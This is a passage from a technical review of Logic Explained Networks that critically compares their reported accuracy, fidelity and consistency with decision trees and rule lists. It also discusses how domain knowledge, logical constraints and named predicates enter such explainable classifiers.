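The hospital task (MIMIC-II) is to predict from 90 yes-or-no features whether an intensive-care patient will recover or die. The database covers 32,536 patients, but the researchers dropped incomplete records. In the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) task, the formulas use the 82 broader indices to tell electoral democracies from other regimes. The digit task (MNIST) is to tell odd from even. The bird task (CUB) is to name one of 200 species from 108 concepts, each present in at least ten species.

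The tests mainly compare Logic Explained Networks with decision trees and Bayesian rule lists. A Bayesian rule list is an ordered series of "if … else if …" rules. To build one, a program collects combinations of features that often occur together (at most two features each in these tests), then uses Bayesian statistics to choose among them. Decision trees and Bayesian rule lists classify with their own rules, so their fidelity is 100% by construction, and Barbiero and colleagues didn't compute it.

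The comparison somewhat favours the LEN. Barbiero and colleagues tuned their entropy network so that both its classifications and its formulas were accurate, but ran the rule lists on default settings because tuning them would have taken too long. They also limited the decision trees to five successive tests (30 for the bird data) to keep the rules short.

The table gives their 2021 results for the entropy network and the decision tree. Everything is in per cent except the number of terms.

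| Task | Classifier | Model accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Terms | Fidelity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | Entropy network | 79.1 | 66.9 | 3.5 | 79.1 | 28.8 |
| MIMIC-II | Decision tree | 77.5 | 69.2 | 66.6 | 100 | 40.5 |
| V-Dem | Entropy network | 94.5 | 89.9 | 3.1 | 90.9 | 46.3 |
| V-Dem | Decision tree | 85.6 | 85.5 | 30.2 | 100 | 72.0 |
| MNIST | Entropy network | 99.8 | 99.6 | 50.0 | 99.6 | 100 |
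| MNIST | Decision tree | 99.8 | 99.7 | 47.5 | 100 | 41.7 |
| CUB | Entropy network | 93.0 | 95.2 | 3.7 | 99.9 | 35.5 |
| CUB | Decision tree | 81.6 | 89.4 | 45.9 | 100 | 21.5 |

Model accuracy is the share of unseen inputs that the classifier gets right. Explanation accuracy measures how well the formulas alone identify the true classes. Fidelity measures how well the formulas match the network's answers. Consistency measures how often the same concepts reappear in the formulas when the researchers repeat the training on different parts of the data.

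### Short rules, at what price?

The clearest result is that the entropy network's formulas are short. On every task but the digits, they have between three and four terms, while the decision tree's have at least 30. Even a tree limited to five tests per path can have 32 paths, and each path to a class adds a clause of up to five literals to that class's formula.

The entropy network also classifies better than the tree, by 9 points on V-Dem and 11 on CUB. Its 1.5-point lead on the hospital data may well be chance, because each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, scored 93.1% on V-Dem and 91.9% on CUB, so much of the tree's deficit may come from using a single tree of limited depth.

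The entropy network lost very little accuracy by choosing few concepts. Ordinary networks scored almost the same, with 94.5% on V-Dem and 93.1% on CUB. An ordinary network got 6.9% of the CUB birds wrong here, but 17.5% in Koh and colleagues' 2020 tests. Something in the set-up must account for such a large gap, so it would be unsafe to compare scores across the two papers.

Against Bayesian rule lists, the entropy network's advantage is in length and speed, not in the accuracy of the formulas:

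| Task | Explanation accuracy: rule list | Explanation accuracy: entropy network | Terms: rule list | Time: rule list | Time: entropy network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 70.6 | 66.9 | 57.7 | 7 minutes | 23 seconds |
| V-Dem | 91.2 | 89.9 | 145.7 | 6.3 hours | 1 minute |
| MNIST | 99.8 | 99.6 | 1,352.3 | 43 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| CUB | 96.0 | 95.2 | 8.9 | 3 days | 2.9 minutes |

The times include training. The rule lists are more accurate on all four tasks, but by at most four points. They are probably long because a rule applies only if every earlier rule has failed, so in DNF it has to include the negations of the earlier conditions. On birds, the rule lists take three days, but they are slightly more accurate and still fairly short, averaging just under nine terms.

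Barbiero and colleagues' method takes between 20 and nearly 400 times as long to train as a decision tree, although they describe its training time as only slightly higher. The difference hardly matters in practice, because the tree never takes more than nine seconds to train.

They also state that the entropy network's explanations are always "non-dominated", meaning that no rival method's explanations are both shorter and more accurate. By their own figures, this is true for three of the four tasks but not for the digits, where the tree's formulas are shorter (47.5 terms against 50) and slightly more accurate (99.74% against 99.62%).

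In the abstract of their 2023 journal article, Ciravegna and colleagues wrote that LENs may classify better than these rivals while giving "more compact and meaningful explanations". The 2021 results support the claim that the explanations are more compact, but none of the measures in the table tests whether they are meaningful.

### Two accuracies on different scales

On the hospital data, the entropy network is right 79.1% of the time and its formulas score 66.9%. This 12-point gap doesn't by itself show that accuracy was lost in extracting the formulas, because the decision tree also drops, from 77.5% to 69.2%, even though a tree is equivalent to its formulas.

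The drop comes from a change of measure. Explanation accuracy is an average of F1 scores, one for each class. With *TP* for the members of a class that the formula accepts, *FP* for the outsiders it accepts and *FN* for the members it misses,

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

Suppose 25 of 100 patients die, and a rule predicts 15 deaths, ten of them correctly. It classifies those ten and 70 of the 75 survivors correctly, so its accuracy is 80%. Its F1 score is 20/(20 + 5 + 15), or 50%, for the class "dies" and 140/(140 + 15 + 5), or 87.5%, for "recovers". The average F1 is about 69%. This average gives the rarer class as much weight as the common one, so a rule that misses most deaths scores poorly.

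For birds, the change of measure has the opposite effect, raising the tree's score from 81.6% to 89.4%. This is probably because the classifier must pick one of 200 species, while each formula is only a yes-or-no test for one species.

The μ network keeps one selection of concepts and leaves its later layers unrestricted. In Ciravegna and colleagues' tests on MIMIC-II, it scored 80.0% and its formulas scored 71.8%. This gap is no larger than the tree's, so it isn't evidence by itself that the formulas misrepresent the network. Fidelity is a much more direct test of that.

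### How often the formula and the network disagree

The μ network's fidelity on MIMIC-II was 88.4%, so the formula's and the network's predictions would differ for 116 of every 1,000 patients. The entropy network's fidelity was 79.1%, so the predictions would differ for 209. These figures are hard to reconcile with the perfect match that Ciravegna and colleagues claimed for networks that explain themselves.

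Barbiero and colleagues report fidelity above 90% on every task except MIMIC-II. They still conclude that their method is very close to a transparent model and is a viable route to safe deployment. But MIMIC-II is the only medical task of the four, and the one where a wrong explanation could do the most harm. A doctor who assumed that the model followed the formula would be wrong for one patient in five.

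The meaning of the 99.9% fidelity for CUB depends on how the researchers averaged over the 200 species, which their definition doesn't specify. Each species makes up about one photograph in 200, so if they counted yes-or-no agreement separately for each species, a formula that rejected every photograph would agree with the network about 99.5% of the time. The ψ network, in which every neuron has its own rule, scored only 77.3% on the same task, so either they used a stricter count or the ψ network's formulas accepted far too many birds.

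The ψ network was supposed to be the most interpretable design of all, but it did worst throughout, with fidelities of 51.6% on MIMIC-II, 69.7% on V-Dem and 65.7% on MNIST. On a question with two possible answers, a coin toss would agree with the network half the time, so the formulas for MIMIC-II, the hospital dataset, revealed almost nothing about the network. In their 2023 overview, Ciravegna and colleagues suggest extracting one formula from the inputs and outputs of the whole network. This avoids accumulating errors from each layer, but it would also give up the neuron-by-neuron reading that the design was meant to provide.

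All these fidelities come from cross-validation, in which each of five runs holds back a different fifth of the data for testing. Barbiero and colleagues call them "out-of-distribution", which normally means the test data come from a different source, such as another hospital. The procedure they describe tests only on new records from the same collection, so the rules could match the network less often on data from other sources.

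LENs explained a separate black box in only one experiment, again on the hospital data. In the 2021 preprint, the μ network's explanation figures for this experiment are identical to those for the ordinary hospital task. Two networks trained on different targets are very unlikely to produce identical results, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is unclear whether the 71.8% describes formulas learned from outcomes or from the black box.

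### Where the disagreements come from

Rounding is the easiest cause to see. Take a network that answers "yes" whenever *c*₁ + *c*₂ is at least 1.2:

| Scores | Sum | Network's answer | Rounded scores | Formula *c*₁ ∧ ¬*c*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.4) | 1.3 | yes | (true, false) | yes |
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.9 | no | (true, false) | yes |

The two inputs share a row in the truth table, so the formula must misclassify one of them. Barbiero and colleagues suggest splitting a concept into finer ones. An extra predicate for "*c*₁ is above 0.8" puts the two inputs in different rows. However, (0.85, 0.2) then shares a row with (0.9, 0.4), and its sum of 1.05 is too low for a "yes". Each split removes some of these collisions but adds a column to the truth table.

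The trouble on MIMIC-II more likely comes from the formulas leaving out most of what the network uses than from rounding, which can't explain much because the features there are already yes-or-no categories. The average formula has 3.5 terms, while the entropy network can still use weakened scores for the rest of the 90 features.

Suppose 200 patients have no liver disease, no stroke and no cancer. The network also takes account of their blood pressure and age, and it predicts recovery for 170 of them and death for 30. Any formula over the three illnesses gives all 200 patients the same answer, so it can match the network on 170 of them at most. More generally, if the network says "yes" to *y*ᵣ inputs in row *r* of the table and "no" to *n*ᵣ, then no formula over the remaining concepts can have a fidelity above

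Σᵣ max(*y*ᵣ, *n*ᵣ) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of inputs. Extraction can do worse than this limit but never better.

The same example exposes a gap in the formal argument for the method. Barbiero and colleagues write the result of extraction as

∀*ĉ*: φ(*ĉ*) ↔ *f̄*(*ĉ*),

where *ĉ* is the rounded list of the concepts that kept their columns and *f̄* is the network's rounded answer. Read literally, this means that the formula and the network always agree. But the notation treats the network's answer as a function of *ĉ*, and for the 200 patients no such function exists, because the same *ĉ* goes with both answers. They do remark that an empirical truth table can contain repeated rows. They don't discuss repeated rows that contradict each other.

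The choice of clauses adds a further mismatch. The program keeps only clauses that make the formula more accurate, and for a LEN that explains itself, accuracy means agreement with the *true* classes. So it tends to drop a clause that correctly describes a mistake of the network. For example, if a wolf classifier also accepts huskies photographed in snow, the clause "snow ∧ collar" would describe this behaviour exactly, but the program would leave it out because it would make the formula worse at identifying wolves. The formula would then make the network look more sensible than it is, which is a problem for anyone who reads formulas to find a model's faults. Choosing clauses by their agreement with the network would avoid this.

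Finally, some patterns of concepts never occurred in the data. Pruning leaves few of these in most cases, but the digit formulas keep all ten concepts, which allow 1,024 patterns, and clearly written digits produce only ten of them. If a sloppy 4 scores above 0.5 for both "four" and "nine", the formulas for "even" and "odd" are both false, but the network can still pick the class with the higher score. Barbiero and colleagues point out that only their method recovered the logically correct rule for this task. Ambiguous images may explain why that rule still scored slightly below the decision tree's.

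The high fidelity on CUB fits this account, since the majority-vote labels leave the formulas only about 200 typical patterns to separate.

### Would a second run give the same rule?

Barbiero and colleagues measured consistency by counting how often the same concepts appeared in a formula across the five runs. Presumably, a concept that appears in one run out of five scores 20%, and the measure averages these scores. If so, the lowest possible score is 20%. The entropy network's 28.8% on MIMIC-II would mean that a typical concept appeared in only one or two of the five formulas, and the tree's 40.5% would mean that it appeared in about two.

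These runs used largely the same patients, so a hospital that retrained its network on slightly different records could expect a rule about different illnesses, even if the predictions were about as accurate as before. Both rules could still be true, since many of the 90 features overlap and several short rules may do equally well. A doctor therefore shouldn't read much into the absence of a feature from the formula, or treat the features in it as the causes of death.

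Consistency is also a crude measure. It is based on which concepts appear in a formula, not how they are combined, so "cancer ∧ stroke" and "cancer ∨ ¬stroke" would count as a perfect match. It also favours long formulas, because a rule that includes every concept will include the same ones every time. The entropy network scores 100% on MNIST for this reason, as each clause lists all ten digits. Barbiero and colleagues describe their network as a close second to Bayesian rule lists. Averaged over the four tasks, the entropy network scores 53% and the rule lists 62%. Over the three tasks other than MNIST, the decision tree scores higher than the entropy network, 45% to 37%, though its much longer formulas help it here.

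The formulas' accuracy is also more sensitive to the training settings than the network's. Barbiero and colleagues tried 12 combinations of temperature and entropy penalty on V-Dem. The network's accuracy stayed between 94.1% and 94.9%, while the explanation accuracy ranged from 85.5% to 90.2%. Choosing settings by the network's accuracy alone could therefore lead to worse rules.

### Evidence since 2021

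All the LEN scores above come from the researchers who designed the networks. Later work by others mostly bears on them indirectly. In AIhub's *tell explaining neural networks using logic* (2025), the developers of a competing network say that LENs' truth tables strike a good balance, but they built a network that converts directly into logic. Perreault and colleagues made a similar choice in 2025 with Neural Logic Networks. Such designs are meant to remove the gap between formula and classifier rather than measure it.

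Fidelity measures how closely the formula matches the network that receives the concept scores, so it doesn't test the earlier step from photographs to concepts. It would be just as high if "black wings" really meant "has a crow's head", the kind of substitution that Saralajew and colleagues found in their 2026 audit.

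## How can rules be made to comply with prior domain knowledge?

A formula can match its network on every photograph and still be unacceptable to an expert. Any zoologist would reject the wolf rule, "snow ∧ tree ↔ wolf", because wolves also live on bare rock. Domain knowledge consists of facts or constraints like this that people know before training, such as "every albatross is a seabird".

People can apply such knowledge at several points, which are easy to confuse:

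- They can choose the concepts that the rules may mention.
- They can penalize the network during training for predictions that violate a known rule.
- They can build the network so that its predictions never violate the rule.
- They can restrict which rules may serve as explanations.

Domain knowledge enters a standard LEN only through the choice of concepts. Ciravegna and colleagues require named predicates as inputs and mention other human knowledge only as something developers could add. Leaving "snow" off the list of concepts keeps it out of the formula, but the list doesn't limit how the network combines the remaining concepts. A LEN that learned to recognize wolves by their scenery will therefore produce the snow-and-tree rule, even if that rule contradicts what the zoologist knows.

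This is useful for anyone looking for faults. Suppose the developers rewrote the formula as "pointed ears ∧ bushy tail ↔ wolf" to satisfy the zoologist, without changing the network. The new rule would be a less accurate description of the network, even though it described wolves better. To get a sensible rule that is also faithful to the network, they would have to change what the network learns.

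### Penalizing violations during training

One way is to add a term to the network's loss that measures how badly its scores violate the known rule. *On the Two-fold Role of Logic Constraints in Deep Learning* (Ciravegna, 2025), a doctoral thesis published as a book, computes this term with a t-norm, a function that extends AND to scores between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, AND is multiplication and NOT is 1 minus the score.

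A photograph violates "albatross → seabird" when it shows an albatross AND NOT a seabird. If the scores are *a* for "albatross" and *s* for "seabird", the penalty is

*a*(1 − *s*).

An "albatross" score of 0.9 and a "seabird" score of 0.4 give a penalty of 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54. Raising "seabird" to 0.8 reduces the penalty to 0.18, and lowering "albatross" to 0.2 reduces it to 0.12. The "seabird" score is wrong if the photograph shows an albatross, while the "albatross" score is wrong if it shows a crow. Because the penalty is 0.54 in both cases, it shows that the scores are inconsistent but not which one is wrong.

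Training still has to change something, and what it changes depends on the arithmetic used for AND. Riegel and colleagues list three functions that would serve. The last two columns below give the rate at which each penalty falls as one of the scores changes:

| Function for *x* AND *y* | Penalty | Rate when "seabird" rises | Rate when "albatross" falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *xy* | 0.54 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
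| max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| min(*x*, *y*) | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |

With the minimum, the penalty at first changes only the output for "seabird", even if the photograph shows a crow. These differences come from the choice of function, not from facts about birds.

If the photograph has a label, cross-entropy can correct a push in the wrong direction by moving the scores towards the right answer. But much of the appeal of a penalty is that it also works on photographs without labels, where nothing makes that correction. A network can also avoid the penalty by never recognizing an albatross, since *a* = 0 makes the product 0.

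The penalty also depends on the rule's wording. "If it is an albatross, it is an albatross and a seabird" is logically equivalent to the original, but multiplication gives 0.9 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.576 instead of 0.54. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) removes this dependence. It treats each score as the probability that its statement is true, independently of the others, and adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of true and false that satisfy the rule. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of that sum. For the albatross, only the combination "albatross, not seabird" violates the rule, so the sum is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46 and the loss is 0.78. Equivalent rules allow the same combinations, so they always have the same loss.

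For the rule "exactly one of these classes is true", the loss is

−log Σᵢ *p*ᵢ Πⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − *p*ⱼ).

The loss is 0.38 when three classes have scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and 0.80 when the scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The loss is therefore lower for a confident answer, but it is the same whichever class scores 0.8.

Xu and colleagues tested this rule on handwritten digits in 2017. With 100 labelled images and the rest unlabelled, an ordinary network classified 78.5% of the test digits correctly, and adding the semantic loss raised this to 98.4%. With every training image labelled, the network scored 99.34% without the semantic loss and 99.36% with it, so the knowledge helped only when labels were scarce. Most of that gain seems achievable without logic, since a plain penalty on uncertain predictions reached 96.3% with the same 100 labels.

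Semantic loss is easier to justify for complicated constraints, such as "the selected segments form a path from A to B", because Xu and colleagues know of no straightforward way to express these as a penalty on uncertainty. It can require a lot of computation, since the number of patterns that satisfy a rule can grow exponentially with the number of statements. Xu and colleagues use automated reasoning to avoid adding up every pattern separately.

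### Learning constraints as well as obeying them

An expert may know only some of the relations between classes. In *A Constraint-Based Approach to Learning and Explanation*, Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues (2020) designed a system that takes known constraints and learns new ones. It has two networks. One classifies the inputs, with a penalty for violating the known constraints. The other receives the class scores and learns relations among them, each holding on a different part of the data. The system then retrains the classifier with the learned relations as additional constraints, updates the relations, and repeats. At the end, a truth table for each neuron turns the relations into formulas, as in a ψ network.

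The researchers tried this on digits with 12 outputs: the ten digits, "even" and "odd". A prediction counted as correct only if all 12 were right. The learned constraints raised accuracy from 31.7% to 46.5% with one labelled example per class, and from 84.5% to 86.7% with 100. Some of the learned rules state obvious facts that nobody had supplied, such as that a digit is either odd or even but not both. On photographs of objects and their parts, one rule combined having a beak with having no ears or nose.

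The labels were the only constraints given in these experiments, so the results show the benefit of discovered relations rather than of an expert's knowledge. The method also risks circularity, because the classifier has to satisfy relations learned from its own scores. If it systematically mistakes 4s for 9s early on, the mistake could become part of a constraint. The gains in accuracy suggest that this didn't do much harm in these tests.

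### Guarantees by construction

A penalty discourages a network from violating the rules but doesn't prevent it. d'Avila Garcez and Odense call this a soft encoding of knowledge. An older approach sets the weights by hand before training so that the network implements the known rules exactly. The network provably follows the rules at first, but training can undo this. Guaranteeing compliance after training requires a part of the network that training can't change.

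The softmax layer at the end of most classifiers is an example that few people think of as logic. The program selects the class with the largest softmax share. d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that every network with such an output encodes the same set of rules, one per class:

*Y*₁ ↔ ¬*Y*₂ ∧ ¬*Y*₃ ∧ … ∧ ¬*Y*ₙ, and so on.

Whatever the weights, the classifier selects exactly one class (ties aside). It will also select exactly one digit for a photograph of a shoe.

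Softmax can't enforce "albatross → seabird", because both statements have to be true together. A simple layer that can is

*s*′ = max(*s*, *a*),

which replaces the "seabird" score with the "albatross" score whenever that is higher. Scores of 0.9 and 0.4 become 0.9 and 0.9. With the same cut-off for both, no photograph can then count as an albatross without also counting as a seabird. Lowering the "albatross" score to min(*a*, *s*), or 0.4, would give the same guarantee. With the maximum, a crow mistaken for an albatross is also mistaken for a seabird. With the minimum, a real albatross may lose its correct label because the network failed to recognize a seabird. The designer has to choose between these errors without seeing the photograph.

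The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) describes a similar pattern in most of the work it covers: people write the knowledge as "if F, then A" and use the value of F to determine the value of A.

Building a network from logical rules doesn't always preserve their exact meaning. In *NeuralLog*, Guimarães and Santos Costa (2021) translate a logic program into a network that multiplies for AND and adds for OR. Two separate proofs of the same fact, each with a value of 1, therefore add up to 2, which isn't a truth value. They acknowledge that the network may not have exactly the same meaning as the program.

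Even a perfect guarantee covers only the network's predictions, not the formulas extracted from it. Suppose a LEN that also predicts "seabird" yields the formula "webbed feet ∨ hooked bill" for that class. A bird with hidden feet and a straight bill does not satisfy this formula, but it can still satisfy the Laysan albatross formula if it has the required crown, wings and tail. This can happen even if the network would never predict "Laysan albatross" without also predicting "seabird".

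A program can look for such cases by testing whether any pattern of concepts makes

φ(albatross) ∧ ¬φ(seabird)

true. If so, replacing the seabird formula with "φ(seabird) ∨ φ(albatross)" removes the conflict. But the repaired formula may match the network less well than the old one, so its fidelity has to be measured again. Debot and colleagues' check on "bald" and "wavy hair" had no such problem, because their model classifies with the rules that they checked.

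### Restricting which rules may explain

Experts may have firm views on what counts as a reason even when they have no facts to impose. The rule "the review contains 'is', so it is positive" is easy to read, but nobody would accept it as a reason. *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2022) presents SELOR, a framework designed to avoid such rules. SELOR replaces the last layer of an existing network with one that generates a rule for each input, then predicts the class from that rule.

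If α is the condition of a rule, *x* the input, *y* the class and *b* the human's prior beliefs about rules, the model is

*p*(*y* | *x*, *b*) ∝ Σ *p*(*b* | α) *p*(*y* | α) *p*(α | *x*),

where the sum runs over the possible conditions.

The factor *p*(*b* | α) is the human prior. A hard prior sets it to 0 for any condition a person has ruled out, for example because it is too long or uses the wrong kind of feature. A soft prior would make some permitted conditions less likely than others, but Lee and colleagues didn't implement one, so in their tests people controlled the form of the rules and the available features. SELOR has no direct way to include a fact such as "every albatross is a seabird".

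The factor *p*(*y* | α) is the rule's confidence, which comes from the training data. If *n* examples satisfy the condition, *m* of them belong to class *y*, and there are *K* classes, then

*p*(*y* | α) ≈ (*m* + β) / (*n* + *K*β).

The constant β reduces confidence in rules with little evidence. With two classes and β = 1, a condition that is right for 900 of 1,000 reviews scores 0.90, one that is right for nine of ten scores 0.83, and one that is right for a single review scores 0.67. One experiment had 6.25 trillion possible conditions, far too many to count examples for each, so SELOR counts examples for about 10,000 conditions and trains a small network to estimate the rest.

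The last factor, *p*(α | *x*), is the probability that the network generates the condition α for the input *x*. The network builds the condition one feature at a time, using only features that the human permits and the input has.

Lee and colleagues compared SELOR with the networks it was built on, using restaurant and other business reviews, clickbait headlines and a table of adult incomes. Averaged over five combinations of data and network, SELOR scored 77.97 and the original networks 77.98 on a measure that rewards ranking members of a class above non-members. But on clickbait, SELOR scored two points lower than the original network with one language model and slightly higher with another.

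They also asked nine native English speakers to judge explanations for 50 reviews and 50 people from the income data. The table gives the percentage of explanations that the participants considered good. RCN is a model that chooses from a fixed set of rules, and SENN is a model that gives weights to features:

| Method | Reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| SELOR | 94.4 | 90.7 |
| LIME | 89.8 | 42.7 |
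| Anchors | 84.4 | 52.7 |
| RCN | 64.0 | 60.9 |
| SENN | 34.4 | 46.0 |

Unlike the LEN tests, this study involved readers, but they judged whether an explanation was a reasonable basis for the prediction, not whether the model had actually relied on it. To keep the comparison fair, they saw every explanation as a list of features, so the study provides little evidence about whether logical notation helps. Still, the large lead on incomes is hard to attribute to presentation.

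SELOR predicts from the rule alone, but an opaque network still chooses the rule. That network resembles the selector in Debot and colleagues' model, but SELOR estimates each rule's confidence from the whole training set, so the network can't attach an arbitrary rule to a decision it has already made.

*Human-Driven FOL Explanations of Deep Learning* also lets people state preferences about explanations. It trains the explaining and classifying networks together, so these preferences can change the predictions too.

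### When knowledge changes what a formula means

Domain knowledge can also matter after training, when the network and its formula are fixed. A reader can safely use the short rule for even digits, "¬one ∧ ¬three ∧ ¬five ∧ ¬seven ∧ ¬nine", only if they know that every image contains a digit, because an image without one would also satisfy the rule.

Ten concepts allow 1,024 patterns of true and false, and three candidate formulas for "even" treat them very differently:

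| Formula for "even" | Patterns that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Exactly one digit is present, and it is even | 5 |
| No odd digit is present | 32 |
| At least one even digit is present | 992 |

If exactly one digit is present, only ten patterns remain, and all three formulas agree on every one of them.

Prior domain knowledge can make part of a formula redundant. Suppose a hospital table divides age into "low", "middle" and "high" bands, with each patient in exactly one band. Then "high age ∧ ¬low age" reduces to "high age", because nobody in the high band can be in the low one. Without that fact, the two formulas are not equivalent, and a program that counts terms would treat the longer one as more complex.

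One rule that Ciravegna and colleagues learned in 2020 has the same problem. It describes a group of odd digits as odd, not even, and at most one of 1, 5, 7 and 9. If each image contains exactly one digit, the last condition is always true and the rule just means "odd and not even".

The Quine–McCluskey algorithm lets a user mark rows of the truth table as impossible, and it assigns those rows whichever output makes the formula shorter. If every image contains exactly one digit, this would reduce the 50-term formula for "even" to five terms. LEN extraction treats all patterns missing from the data the same way, whether they are impossible or just rare, and only someone with domain knowledge can say which are impossible.

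The same idea applies to formal explanations, which come with a logical guarantee. A formal explanation of a prediction is a set of the input's literals that forces the prediction, so that no change to the other concepts could alter it. A minimal one contains no literal that could be left out. If *K* stands for the background constraints, the requirement becomes

∀*c*: *K*(*c*) ∧ φ(*c*) → class(*c*).

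Patterns that violate *K* no longer count as possible changes.

Suppose a classifier answers "even" when none of the five odd digits is present, and it is shown a 4. Without background constraints, the explanation needs all five negations, because adding any odd digit to the image would change the answer. With the constraint that exactly one digit is present, "four" is enough. Constraints never make the shortest explanation longer, because an explanation that works for all patterns also works for the patterns the constraints allow.

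But the guarantee then depends on *K*. If two digits appear in the same image, "four" no longer guarantees the answer "even". A complete explanation would include the assumption, as in "because it is a 4, and each image contains exactly one digit".

### Rejecting inputs that break the rules

Known rules can also help after training by flagging suspicious predictions. An adversarial attack changes an input slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies it. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, studied classifiers that can give one image several labels. They trained these classifiers to satisfy known relations among the labels and rejected inputs whose predictions violated those relations. The method needs no examples of attacks.

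The albatross rule can detect a mistake only if the resulting scores contradict the rule. Suppose a photograph of a crow scores 0.1 for both "albatross" and "seabird". The violation is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If an attacker raises only "albatross" to 0.9, the violation rises to 0.81, and a program that rejects anything above, say, 0.3 will catch the change. If the attacker raises both scores to 0.9, the violation is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, the same as for the original photograph, so the program will miss the change.

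Melacci and colleagues found that constraints help most when the attacker doesn't know them. They also designed an attack that uses knowledge of the constraints, which is the fairer test for a system whose rules are public or easy to guess, such as "every albatross is a seabird".

*Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, describes consistency checks that either correct or discard a prediction that violates known rules. To correct a prediction, the program has to decide which score to change, which is the same difficulty as with the 0.9 and 0.4 earlier. Discarding the prediction avoids that decision, but someone then has to deal with the input.

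Ciravegna suggests using the known rules in active learning, where a program chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label next. His method chooses the examples that most violate the rules. For example, if a network recognizes a muzzle in a photograph but not the dog it belongs to, its answers violate "muzzle → dog", and the person can supply the missing label. His thesis reports better results from this method than from choosing the images on which the network is least certain, especially when there are many known rules. Choosing by uncertainty can miss unfamiliar images on which the network is confidently wrong, but its answers on those images may still contradict one another.

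### What if the knowledge is wrong?

The rule "muzzle → dog" is false in general because horses have muzzles too, and the harm it does depends on how people use it. In active learning, it wastes someone's time on labelling a photograph of a horse. As a test for rejecting predictions, it discards correct ones. As a hard guarantee, it forces every horse with a visible muzzle to be classified as a dog.

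The effect of a penalty is harder to predict. d'Avila Garcez and Odense write that a soft encoding can find "a reasonable compromise" between knowledge and data that contradict each other. How reasonable it is depends on the weight *w* that the developers give to the penalty. Take a horse with a "muzzle" score of 1 and the correct label "not a dog". If the network's "dog" score is *f*, cross-entropy contributes −log(1 − *f*). The product penalty adds *w*(1 − *f*), while semantic loss adds −*w* log *f*. The "dog" score that minimizes the total is:

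| Weight *w* | Product penalty | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

With a small weight, the product penalty has no effect on this photograph. With a weight of 5, the network would call the horse a dog despite a correct label. (This assumes that the network can fit the photograph without regard to the others.)

If a LEN learned the false rule in this way, the extracted formula could still have perfect fidelity. An expert might then take the formula as confirmation of the rule, but it would not be independent evidence because the developers had imposed the rule in training. Developers could test whether the rule helps by training a second network without the penalty and comparing the two on labelled test data.

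Logical Neural Networks reveal some conflicts, for example when the albatross rule gives "seabird" a lower bound of 0.9 and other evidence gives it an upper bound of 0.4. Riegel and colleagues count this as resilience to inconsistent knowledge, but the bounds don't show whether the rule or the evidence is wrong.

Correct knowledge can also fail to help. d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn of reasoning shortcuts, in which a network satisfies every rule but learns the wrong meanings for its concepts.

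Another option is to derive the constraints from data instead of asking experts. *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* (2025) treats records of computer-network traffic as examples that obey unknown rules, and tries to find a minimal set of constraints that describes them. The search is NP-complete even for restricted logical languages, so no known method is fast in every case. Constraints found this way should at least fit the data they came from. But the paper lists the specifics of a particular deployment as a source of rules, alongside protocols and general principles, so a rule that holds on one company's network may fail on another's.

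Human knowledge about which features matter can be mistaken, as Lee and colleagues found with SELOR. In its explanations for business reviews, they noticed that the word "vegas" often appeared as a reason for a positive prediction. It seemed irrelevant to customer satisfaction, so they removed it from the permitted features without retraining the model. This affected 169 reviews. Some of the new explanations used more meaningful words, such as "worth", while others substituted "las". In at least one review with no obvious sign of the customer's opinion, a correct prediction became wrong, and the researchers concluded that "vegas" may have been the most useful clue available. They suggest discouraging the word with a soft prior instead of banning it.

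## Why must the inputs be named predicates, and where can the predicates come from?

Lee and colleagues may have been wrong to remove "vegas" from the features that SELOR is allowed to use, but they could discuss the decision because "vegas" is a word, whereas nobody could have judged whether "feature 212" was irrelevant. A LEN needs named inputs for the same reason. Each column of its truth table becomes a literal in the formula, and a reader can follow the formula only if that column has a name that means the same thing for every input.

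Extraction by itself needs much less. Any number between 0 and 1 will do, since the program only has to cut it at 0.5, and the brightness of a pixel is such a number. The MNIST digits are 28 pixels wide and 28 high, so a LEN could take 784 inputs of the form *p*(row, column), meaning "the pixel at this position is bright". It might then yield

zero ↔ *p*(14, 8) ∧ ¬*p*(14, 14) ∧ *p*(14, 20).

By plotting the pixels on a grid, a reader could work out that this formula describes a ring, since they are bright on the left, dark in the middle and bright on the right. That works only because the makers of MNIST centred every digit. If the same zero moves four pixels to the right, its left stroke leaves column 8 and the formula becomes false. In a collection of bird photographs, the pixel at (14, 8) shows a wing in one picture and the sky in another. An ornithologist would learn nothing from a formula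 over such pixels, even if it matched the network's output on every photograph.

The names don't affect the computation. Swapping the labels "yellow forehead" and "hooked bill" would change the blackbird formula to "hooked bill ∧ black primary colour", but its fidelity, accuracy and length would stay the same.

Ciravegna and colleagues call the need for symbolic inputs and outputs "the main limitation of our framework". This need applies to outputs even when a LEN is trained without labels, because someone still has to name the clusters it produces. Barbiero and colleagues make the same point about their entropy network. Both groups suggest that automatic concept discovery might reduce the effort of labelling, but neither tests this.

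### Tables: where to put the cut-offs

A hospital table already has named columns, but many of them contain measurements, and "blood pressure 141" is not true or false. The LEN researchers therefore gave each band of values, such as "high blood pressure", its own column. Suppose "normal" systolic pressure runs from 100 up to 140 and "high" from 140 up to 180:

| Patient | Pressure | True predicate |
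|---|---|---|
| A | 138 | normal |
| B | 141 | high |
| C | 178 | high |

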